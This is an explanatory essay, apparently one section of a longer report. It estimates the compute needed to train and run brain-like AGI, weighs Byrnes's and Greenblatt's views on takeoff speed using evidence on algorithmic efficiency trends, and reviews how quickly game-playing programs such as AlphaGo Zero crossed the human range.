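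Researchers can make this saving only if they know what the calculator is calculating. Nobody yet knows what the cortex is calculating, so the argument applies to a late stage of research, when people understand the algorithm well enough to leave out the biology.

Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which fits on a gaming card. He raised this upper estimate to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so an AGI that needed 100 would have to use several cards or keep most of its knowledge in slower memory. Byrnes kept his original probabilities because he had already allowed for errors of this size.

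To estimate the compute for training an AGI rather than running one, he again uses the comparison with people. Raising an engineer takes about twenty years of brain activity, so training takes about 20 times as much compute as a year of work. At 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, that is 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. *Foom & Doom 1* puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for LLMs in 2022, with GPT-4 as the reference point. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about a third of the 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> upper bound, so the two essays agree fairly well.

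Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, extrapolated from LLMs and suggested that training takes several hundred million times as much compute as a year of work. If the ratio were 300 million instead of 20, the same system would need about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP to train, or 50,000 times as much as GPT-4. The choice of ratio therefore affects the estimate much more than whether a synapse needs one operation or 100.

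Byrnes has no full explanation for the gap, but he mentions the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, and people die long before that. Even if Shulman is right, twenty years is enough for the brain's own algorithm to produce a competent adult. Karnofsky's ratio would apply if researchers built a brain-sized system but didn't find a way for it to learn from as little experience as a person does.

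### Whether training could take two weeks

A chip running at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second would take about 6.3 years to perform 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Finishing in two weeks would require about 165 such chips, or 17 H100s. Greenblatt's figure of 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would require about 250 H100s for the same two weeks.

Byrnes expects researchers to train a system from birth to adult level in a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s. Ten H100s at full speed would take 23 days, so his numbers are roughly consistent. He says training might take many months on a single gaming card. That would require the card to reach nearly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. According to a reply under his 2023 essay, an RTX 4090 can reach such speeds only when it multiplies large matrices with few zeros.

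Besides needing enough chips, the system would have to go through its experience about 520 times as fast as a child to fit twenty years into two weeks. Byrnes assumes a speed-up of at least 100 from faster thinking, parallel learning and less wasted time. With a speed-up of exactly 100, training would take about ten weeks.

Faster thinking alone probably can't provide all of this. A chip has to read the system's stored knowledge from memory to use it, and an RTX 4090 can read 10 gigabytes about 100 times a second. If the system's knowledge took up 10 gigabytes, and each thought required reading all of it and took a person 0.3 seconds, the system could think at most about 30 times as fast as a person. Byrnes points out that a thought probably uses only a small part of what someone knows, which would raise this limit. If the knowledge took up 100 gigabytes instead, the limit would be ten times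 lower.

The rest has to come from parallel learning, in which many copies of the system have different experiences at the same time and combine what they learn. LLM developers already train this way, processing many passages of text at once and combining the resulting adjustments to the network. Besides shortening training, parallel learning solves much of the memory problem, because the chip can fetch part of the network once and use it for hundreds of copies before fetching the next part.

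Some experience is easy to divide among copies of a system. Five hundred copies that each spend an hour in a different kitchen will probably learn at least as much about kitchens as one copy that spends 500 hours in one kitchen. But some learning has to happen in order. If 500 children each attend two weeks of school, none of them will know calculus, because calculus requires algebra and algebra requires arithmetic.

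Developers could reduce this problem by pooling the lessons often. If 520 copies stopped every hour to share what they had learned, a two-week run would have 336 rounds, each starting from the combined knowledge of all the earlier ones. Nobody knows whether 336 rounds would be enough to build up adult understanding, since that depends on the algorithm. In LLM training, adding more passages to each round eventually brings little further benefit, which is some reason for caution.

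AlphaZero learned in parallel on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, but it played far more games than any person could in a lifetime. Byrnes's argument requires a system that learns in parallel and learns from only about as much experience as one person has. No existing system has done both over a wide range of skills.

The physical world also limits the speed of training. A robot can't pour water 500 times as fast as a person, although 500 robots can pour at the same time. Simulations run faster than real time, but somebody has to build them, and recorded video can't show a learner what its own actions would have caused. Byrnes argues that nobody would accept a year-long training run when a few months of engineering could make it much shorter. That is probably true of the computing, but better engineering can't speed up slow real-world experiments.

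### Whether evolution already did most of the training

A newborn's brain already has structure, which evolved over the half a billion years that animals have had nervous systems. An obvious objection to the lifetime estimate is that this evolution was the equivalent of pre-training, the first stage of an LLM's training. Childhood would then correspond only to the second stage, which takes much less compute, and the lifetime estimate would leave out nearly all of the compute needed.

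Byrnes replies that whatever evolution learned has to fit into the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes in total. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes in a common format, nearly a thousand times as much. The brain has around 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, so even if the genome described nothing else, it would have only one bit for every 16,000 of them.

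Evolution therefore can't have passed on a trained network with a learned value for every connection, as pre-training does. It could have passed on a wiring plan, rules for how synapses change, drives such as hunger and curiosity, and some ready-made reflexes. Byrnes adds that people with the same brain design later invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution could have prepared them for.

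But the genome's small size limits how much information evolution passed on, not how much searching it took to find that information. Cotra's genome anchor illustrates how much compute even a small system could take to train. It assumes a system with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, trained by a process like evolution, in which each piece of feedback takes years of experience. Epoch AI gives her median estimate of the training compute as about 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP.

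Whether AI developers would need the compute for such a search depends on how they find the design. Engineers can reason about why a design failed and read what neuroscientists have discovered, whereas evolution tried random changes and learned very little from each life. Byrnes thinks the brain's inherited settings are simple enough for a small team to work out by trial and error. If he's right, the final training run takes no more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and most of the difficulty is in the research.

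Even so, trial and error uses compute. If each test of a design meant raising a simulated adult, 1,000 tests at 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would use 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as much as training GPT-4. At Greenblatt's figure, they would use 15 times more. Researchers would do many tests on smaller systems or stop them early, but some settings, such as a drive that matters in adolescence, may only show their effects late. The objection about evolution therefore suggests that the whole project could use much more compute than a single run, though it doesn't refute the lifetime estimate for that run.

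### Whether the brain is already close to the limit

Yudkowsky has argued that the brain is a poor computer, and that a machine could do the same thinking with far less compute. He estimated that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. He also noted that a chip can perform a billion sequential steps per second, while neurons can perform about a hundred. His most extreme guess was that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts this, partly because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory.

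Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied both neuroscience and graphics chips, takes the opposite view in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He thinks the brain is close to a Pareto frontier, where improving a design in one respect makes it worse in another. He notes that programmers long ago got everything they could out of Atari game consoles, and that no amount of cleverness would make a modern game engine run on one.

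His first argument is about energy. If the brain handles 10<sup>14</sup> signals a second on 10 watts, each signal uses 10<sup>-13</sup> joules. A machine a million times more efficient would use about one electronvolt per signal, which he says is too little for ordinary computing to be reliable. More exotic designs might work reliably at that energy, but they would probably have to be much larger or slower.

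This argument may well be correct, but it has little to do with how many operations an AGI needs. Byrnes observes that a computer using a thousand times as much power as the brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity. That is less than the minimum wage in many places, so developers would hardly care.

Cannell's second argument is more directly about the algorithm. Evolution tried an enormous number of designs over hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar ones in distantly related animals. AI researchers then found much the same solution, large neural networks that learn to predict. He concludes that a far better approach probably doesn't exist. Byrnes partly agrees, since he usually thinks the brain's design is better than the alternatives people propose. His low estimate requires only an algorithm about as good as the brain's that runs well on a graphics card.

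Cannell and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether a graphics card could run a brain-like system well. In the brain, only a small share of the possible connections exist and few neurons fire at any moment, so most potential signals are zero. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying complete tables of numbers, including the zeros. Cannell estimates that matching the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> signals per second would take perhaps 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second on such chips. With some allowance for memory and design, he estimates that training a human-level AGI would take 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That range includes the compute used to train GPT-4 and is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's figure.

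A reply under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that the brain stores each connection where it uses it, but a graphics chip has to fetch it from memory. If each operation needed one byte from memory, the brain's activity would require 10<sup>14</sup> bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can deliver only 10<sup>12</sup>, so just running the system would take 100 cards.

Byrnes compares the brain with GPT-3. He assumes that about a tenth of the cortex does the kind of work GPT-3 does, and that part would perform about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations in the 0.3 seconds it takes to have a thought. A comparable step in GPT-3, including the calculations for learning, takes about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup>. GPT-3 therefore seems to do about ten times as much thinking per operation as the brain.

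The critic recalculated GPT-3's figure as about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> and considered the two roughly equal given the uncertainty. He also argued that the brain's size lets it learn from less data. GPT-3 learned from hundreds of times more language than a person ever hears or reads. In his view, a learner can trade network size against data, and evolution favored a huge network and little data because synapses take few biological resources and childhood is short.

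If he is right, an AGI that learned as quickly as a child would need a network as large as the brain, with terabytes of memory, far more than a single gaming card has. Byrnes instead thinks people learn from little data mainly because their brains use a different algorithm. GPT-3 can't settle this, since it shows only that a graphics chip can process language with about as much compute as the brain uses. To settle it, someone would have to build a small network that learned a language from as few words as a child hears.

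A mature brain-like algorithm would need roughly 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for one training run, taking Byrnes's figure and the middle of Cannell's range as the two ends. At Greenblatt's 2025 price, that would cost between about $7,000 and $7 million. A single gaming card would be enough only near the bottom of the range, and the run would take months, but a well-funded start-up could afford a run anywhere in the range.

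### What the brain can tell us about an unknown algorithm

These figures apply to a system that learns as efficiently as the brain, and the next paradigm may not be that efficient. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for that design, but a better design might use fewer, and a bad one could use far more.

Chess can be played with a much more efficient design than the human brain. Christiano remarked in 2018 that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person. Byrnes guesses that AlphaZero's chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. An estimate of the compute needed for grandmaster chess based on the number of neurons in a grandmaster's brain would have been many orders of magnitude too high. Christiano thought that science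 probably makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

LLMs show that estimates based on the brain can also be too low. GPT-4's training took about 30 times as many operations as a brain would perform in twenty years at 10<sup>15</sup> per second, but it couldn't hold down most jobs that an ordinary adult can learn. In 2020, a $10,000 chip could already perform up to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, which Byrnes considers more than enough to run an AGI. If he is right, people have had sufficient hardware for years without finding the algorithm.

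The brain shows what is possible for a finished algorithm, but the first algorithm that works may need more compute. Byrnes says that if his estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will have missed an important principle the brain uses and made up for it with brute force.

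## Whether the first working version would need a very large computer

Greenblatt expects researchers to rely on this kind of brute force at first. He thinks the first systems of a new paradigm to match top human experts might need roughly 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Those systems would already beat people at some specific tasks. Researchers would then take years to make the method as efficient as the brain.

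If a lifetime is 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, as he estimates, the first successful training run would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and cost about $200 million at his 2025 price. Thirty-two H100s, slightly more than the small team has in his extreme case, would need about 300 years to finish it. A large AI company could finish much sooner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the compute used to train the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would grow from 10<sup>26</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about eight months.

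### Whether compute can replace missing ideas

Greenblatt's argument works only if extra compute can make up for an incomplete algorithm. Sometimes it can. Someone who knows two digits of a three-digit bicycle lock needs at most ten tries to open it, and someone who knows none needs at most 1,000. Similarly, an AI that learns little from each experience could go through more experience, and one that plans badly could compare more plans. But more tries won't open a lock that needs a key, and an algorithm could likewise lack something that extra compute can't replace.

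One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that the brain is more like the combination lock. Evolution found the brain's algorithm through many small changes, each of which had to be useful when it appeared. If the algorithm consists of, say, 20 separate ideas, a system with only some of them should still work, though perhaps extremely inefficiently. Another commenter replied that researchers may not rediscover the ideas in the order evolution found them. The steam engine developed from simpler machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that moves until the last part is in place.

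Byrnes agrees that worse versions will come before better ones. But he thinks a version without some essential part would do only what LLMs can already do, so it wouldn't count as an impressive early version. The argument from evolution is fairly good evidence that incomplete versions can do something, but it leaves open whether a thousand times more compute would raise such a version to human level.

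If compute can replace missing ideas, the company with the largest computer should succeed first. If the compute that the method requires falls tenfold each year, a company that can afford 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP will succeed about two and a half years before a start-up that can afford 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which costs about $670,000. If the requirement falls 60-fold each year, the lead is still 17 months. This assumes that the company is trying the method, and in Byrnes's scenario the large companies may be too busy with LLMs to try it. But it would take only one of them to try a published idea on a bigger computer.

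### How long the waste would last

The time it takes to remove a thousandfold inefficiency depends on how much efficiency improves each year:

years = log 1,000 / log (yearly gain)

The table also shows how long it would take to get from 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which is 15,000 times lower.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years to gain 1,000x | Years to gain 15,000x |
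|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10.0 | 13.9 |
| 3x | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| 10x | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 20x | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 60x | 1.7 | 2.3 |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports published estimates of 3x to 60x a year for LLMs. Even at 60x, more than two years would pass between the first success and a training run small enough for a gaming card. So if Greenblatt is right about the initial waste, he is probably also right that large data centres would lead gaming cards by more than a year. If the first version needed only ten times Byrnes's figure, the gap would shrink to about two years at 3x a year and seven months at 60x.

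### How fast LLMs have become cheaper to train

Anson Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate of LLM efficiency gains in 2024, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that developers could match an earlier model with half the compute after about 8.4 months, which is a gain of nearly 3x a year. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval for the halving time that runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. The estimate covers only the first stage of training, and its data end before the recent growth in reinforcement learning.

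MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a newer and much higher estimate. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each score on a general index of ability, it fits a line through the models that had reached that score with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. The paper's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold.

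One critic objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those models, the critic expected an answer close to the older estimates. Another critic pointed out that newer models may do better on tests because their developers prepared them for those tests, and the author agreed that this was an important limitation.

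The first objection matters less for a new paradigm than for LLMs. Greenblatt expects the first version to be wasteful, as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 apparently were, and wants to know how quickly others could match it with less compute. The critic agrees that others quickly match wasteful models with less compute. MIRI's higher figures may therefore exaggerate how fast the best methods improve but still be a reasonable guide to how fast the compute needed to match an inefficient first version falls.

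Ho reviewed all these estimates, including his own, for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess was 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the figure was between 2x and 50x, and he thought the evidence was poor. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so many of the trends are based on only a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A trend based on those two models alone would give a gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million times, a year.

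Ho's 2024 model also assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found instead that developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need to reach the same ability. That gap also makes Greenblatt's expectation more plausible, since the first group to make a new method work may not be the one that uses compute best.

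Falling prices can be a misleading measure of these gains. The price of using an LLM of a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, lower profit margins and distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger network's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Distillation requires a larger network that has already been trained, so it can greatly reduce the compute needed for the second human-level AI but not for the first.

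### Where the savings came from

If LLMs became 10 times more efficient each year, they would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds so large a gain hard to explain by better algorithms alone, because the two networks are fairly similar.

Ho's 2024 estimate implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the source of this gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the newer components cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM to the transformer, together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying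 the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that save more as the training run gets bigger. For example, one could find a name in a printed phone book by reading the names in order, or by opening the book in the middle, deciding which half contains the name, and repeating. With 1,000 names, the second method takes at most about 10 steps instead of up to 1,000, so it is up to 100 times faster. With a million names, it takes about 20 steps instead of up to a million, so the same method is up to 50,000 times faster because the book is bigger.

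The same effect can make AI algorithms appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a new type of network needs a tenth as much compute as the old type at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the new type needs 1/640 as much as the old one. A company that adopted it at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and then just bought more chips would seem to have made its algorithms another 64 times more efficient.

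Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. To reach an easy score, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. They then extended the trend to the typical large training run of 2023, about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP:

352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of network size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

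This leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. The factor of 3.7 comes from a 2022 correction, when researchers realised that developers had been making their networks too large and training them on too little text. The benefit of this correction also grows with scale. By this account, two changes produced 88% of the explained gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The networks had at most 29 million parameters, about as many as HRM, and the researchers had to extrapolate their results across roughly five orders of magnitude. There is no good independent check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, but its starting models were too similar in size to show whether the savings grow with scale. Ho points out that LLMs improved a lot in the past year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks is easier to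 explain by better data than by size. The 352 figure could be far off, but the basic finding is probably right, because other researchers have also seen transformers gain more than LSTMs from extra compute.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes similar results. On a small version of GPT-2, three improvements that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, whereas the transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. One memory-saving technique from 2019 seemed to offer little at first because researchers tested it on small models that already had enough memory, but it became important once models grew. A small group looking for a new paradigm might likewise try the right idea on a few chips and reject it.

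It is uncertain how much progress would slow if computers stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues, which put the gain in efficiency from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400x. If training runs had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the gain would have been only 155x, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of that 155x comes from the switch to the transformer. Forethought adds that larger computers may make new kinds of methods worth finding, so future progress could also be faster than this record suggests.

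### Whether a brain-like method would have less waste to remove

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) uses these findings to support his view of takeoff. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018. Engineers have also made better use of their chips, but he argues that this has a limit because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. Large training runs already use roughly 30–55% of their chips' maximum speed, which leaves room to improve by a factor of two or three.

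Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about 4x a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their maximum speed, buys more of them, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, they may record a 1.5x algorithmic improvement, although the company is only getting the normal benefit of the chips it bought. Byrnes has never trained an LLM and says he may have misunderstood Amodei.

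His main example is nanochat, a small LLM by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat cost $73, or about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that the saving breaks down like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

He thinks the last factor would hardly apply to brain-like AGI, since it would not imitate text. Excluding the factors for cheaper hardware and better data leaves a factor of 12.5. If the first brain-like system wasted compute only by that factor, training it would take 12.5 human lifetimes of compute, or about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At Greenblatt's price, that would cost $2.5 million, which a start-up could afford.

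Byrnes also expects researchers to remove the waste quickly because each experiment would take little compute. The mistake about network size and data lasted from 2020 to 2022 partly because finding it required many very large training runs. He estimates that ten H100s could train a brain-like system in about three weeks, so a company with 10,000 of them could try 1,000 variants at once.

Byrnes presents this as part of an older disagreement. Some researchers think people quickly get close to the best possible efficiency with the data and hardware they have, while others expect a long series of small improvements that take thousands of person-years. Byrnes associates the first view with Christiano, who is best known for arguing that takeoff will be gradual. In 2018, Christiano suggested that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and other software of 2017, could nearly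 match the best AI of 2017 within three years. Byrnes agrees, except that he thinks new paradigms can be hard to find.

Several people replied that Byrnes had underestimated the gains from better algorithms. One critic listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese LLMs that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including a training method called Muon that reportedly saves about a factor of two by itself. After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate of the core improvements from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10. The same critic pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two later models to match their score on a common-sense test. Byrnes answered that this might be due to data, since Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books.

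A more serious objection is that data and algorithms are hard to separate. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, produced all its own training data by playing against itself, so its better data came from a better algorithm. A brain-like system would also have to choose what to practise, set itself problems and judge how well it had done. Doing these things better could greatly reduce the compute it needs. Byrnes is right that a system that doesn't imitate text gains little from better text, but he can't assume that nothing would take the place of better text.

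Nanochat is also a poor comparison for a first working version, because GPT-2 already had the transformer. If the first brain-like system lacked an idea as important as that, it would be more like an LSTM, and the remaining efficiency gain would be a factor of hundreds or thousands at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured gain depends heavily on the starting point. A series of growing modern transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but when compared with an ordinary transformer it doesn't improve after an initial doubling. Byrnes's factor of 12.5 and Greenblatt's factor of 1,000 could therefore both be reasonable, for first versions at different stages of discovery.

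### Evidence from Go and image recognition

Go-playing programs are a closer comparison because they can learn without human data. Facebook reproduced AlphaZero's approach in ELF OpenGo, which trained on about 2,000 graphics chips for two weeks. In February 2019, little more than a year after AlphaZero appeared, David Wu described a more efficient program, KataGo, in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 chips, using about a fiftieth of the compute. Some of the improvements were specific to Go, but many could apply to other problems.

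The order of events in Go supports Greenblatt, because a large company succeeded first, on a large cluster, and a version that needed much less compute followed. But that version took only about a year, and one researcher did much of the work, which is closer to what Byrnes expects. The 50x saving in compute is also closer to his 12.5x than to 1,000x. Go is a favourable case, though, because researchers can quickly test whether a change helped.

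Image recognition improved more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That is a halving about every 15 months, and at that rate a thousandfold improvement would take almost 13 years. The two cases suggest that a first version is often around 50 times less efficient than later ones, and that the time needed to close the gap varies widely between fields. Neither case shows a thousandfold gap, though one is possible.

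### Why a cheap method would mean a faster takeoff

A method that first works with little compute would probably pass through the human range faster than one that needs a lot, because of the hardware overhang. Suppose the largest computer available can do 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in one training run. If a new method first works at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which costs about $67,000, the computer's owner can rerun it with 5,000 times as much compute almost at once. If it first works at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a larger run has to wait for a larger computer.

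In the second case, if the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a 5,000-fold increase takes the whole industry a little over three years. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead, it takes about two years. In the first case, one company could make the same increase in a single training run.

Such a computer could handle a training run less than twice as large as Greenblatt's figure for the first version (3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP), but 25,000 times larger than Byrnes's (2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP). Much of their disagreement about the length of takeoff follows from this difference.

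The overhang also affects how many copies could run after training. If a brain-like system needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, an H100 is fast enough for about ten copies, provided they fit in its memory. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could then run a million copies. If each copy needed 1,000 times as much compute, the same data centre could run only about 1,000, and they would add much less to the world's research.

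But using the overhang might take longer than a single training run. Settings that work in a small run often fail in a large one, and LLM developers spent two years using the wrong balance of network size and data. A system that learns from experience would also need 5,000 times as much experience, a much larger network, or some of both. The chips might suit the new method badly, as Cannell expects for brain-like networks. These problems could add months, or perhaps a year or two if the method behaved very differently at large scale.

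A wasteful first version doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff either. Any efficiency improvement would apply immediately to the largest computer, so a 1,000-fold gain would have the same effect as making that computer 1,000 times larger. If efficiency improved 3x a year, that gain would take more than six years. At MIRI's highest rate, it would take about 20 months, which is within both Byrnes's and Greenblatt's ranges.

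## How quickly game-playing programs passed from amateur to champion

Games are useful evidence of how long AI has taken to cross the human range, because good players have exact ratings and none of the programs that overtook them was an LLM. But the results seem contradictory. Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the top, yet in 2017 a single program started with random moves and, after 36 hours, was stronger than the program that had beaten one of the world's best players.

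### Decades from beginner to champion

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) is one of a series of case studies. For each game, the researchers looked for the year a program first played as well as a human beginner and the year one first matched the best human players.

| Game | Beginner level | Top level | Years | What marks the top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
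| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | Chinook drew six games with the world champion |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | Rybka's rating passed the highest human rating |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 | AlphaStar beat a strong professional |

Chess has the best data because its players have Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game, and a player who is 200 points ahead wins about 75% of the time. AI Impacts counts 800 as beginner level and 2,882, Magnus Carlsen's record, as the top of the human range. The date when programs reached beginner level is uncertain because it comes from a diagram by Hans Moravec that gives no source. The date when they passed the top depends on what counts as passing it. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997,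 but one match doesn't prove a higher rating, so AI Impacts used 2006, when Rybka was rated 2,902.

The other games required more guesswork. Early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments and had no ratings, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies partly on informed guesses by the programmer of a successful Go program. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes most of its dates from Wikipedia and calls them somewhat unreliable. The draughts program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew from the match because he was ill. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project on the same question, found that some programs have played only against experts, so nobody knows when they passed the average player.

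StarCraft is a video game in which two players command armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the date when programs entered the human range on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. Whether the program AlphaStar reached the top of that range is also doubtful. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that it ranked in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players in 2019, so more than a hundred people may still have been better. Many observers also complained that it won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than a person can, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers this complaint mostly correct.

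These studies start from beginners, whereas Greenblatt's human range starts from the median member of a profession. The best chess program's rating rose by an average of about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006. At that rate, going from professional level, about 2,200, to Carlsen's record rating would have taken 16 of those 49 years.

The number of years also depends on how fast computers were improving. If the computers that ran chess programs doubled in speed every two years, they became about 24 million times faster over those 49 years. The compute used in today's largest training runs grows fivefold each year, and at that rate the same increase takes less than eleven years. A new method with a hardware overhang might get much of that increase at once. A crossing can also be quick without such a jump. AI Impacts (2020) found that image-recognition programs took only three years to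 get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, trained by playing against itself. Its neural network takes the positions of the stones and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network's parameters start out random, so its first moves are random too.

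Before each move, the program looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. The search concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that the search has hardly examined yet. The move it examines most often is usually better than the network's first choice. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the search and its forecast of the winner comes closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which provides better moves to learn from. A person could practise in a similar way by analysing a position for ten minutes and then training until the right move was obvious at a glance. Their next analysis would start from a better first guess.

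After every 1,000 training steps, the new version plays 400 games against the best version so far. If it wins more than 55%, it replaces that version and generates the next practice games by playing itself.

| Hours of training | AlphaGo Zero's play |
|---|---|
| 0 | Random moves |
| 3 | Grabs stones greedily, like a human beginner |
| 19 | Shows the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive |
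| Within 24 | Beats an identical network trained on human games |
| 36 | Overtakes AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| 72 | Beats AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 |

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, capture sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

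AlphaGo Zero needed a lot of hardware to learn this fast. DeepMind used 64 graphics chips just to adjust the network. The program played 4.9 million games in three days. At 0.4 seconds a move and roughly 200 moves a game, those games would take more than 12 years if played one after another, so about 1,500 machines must have been playing at once.

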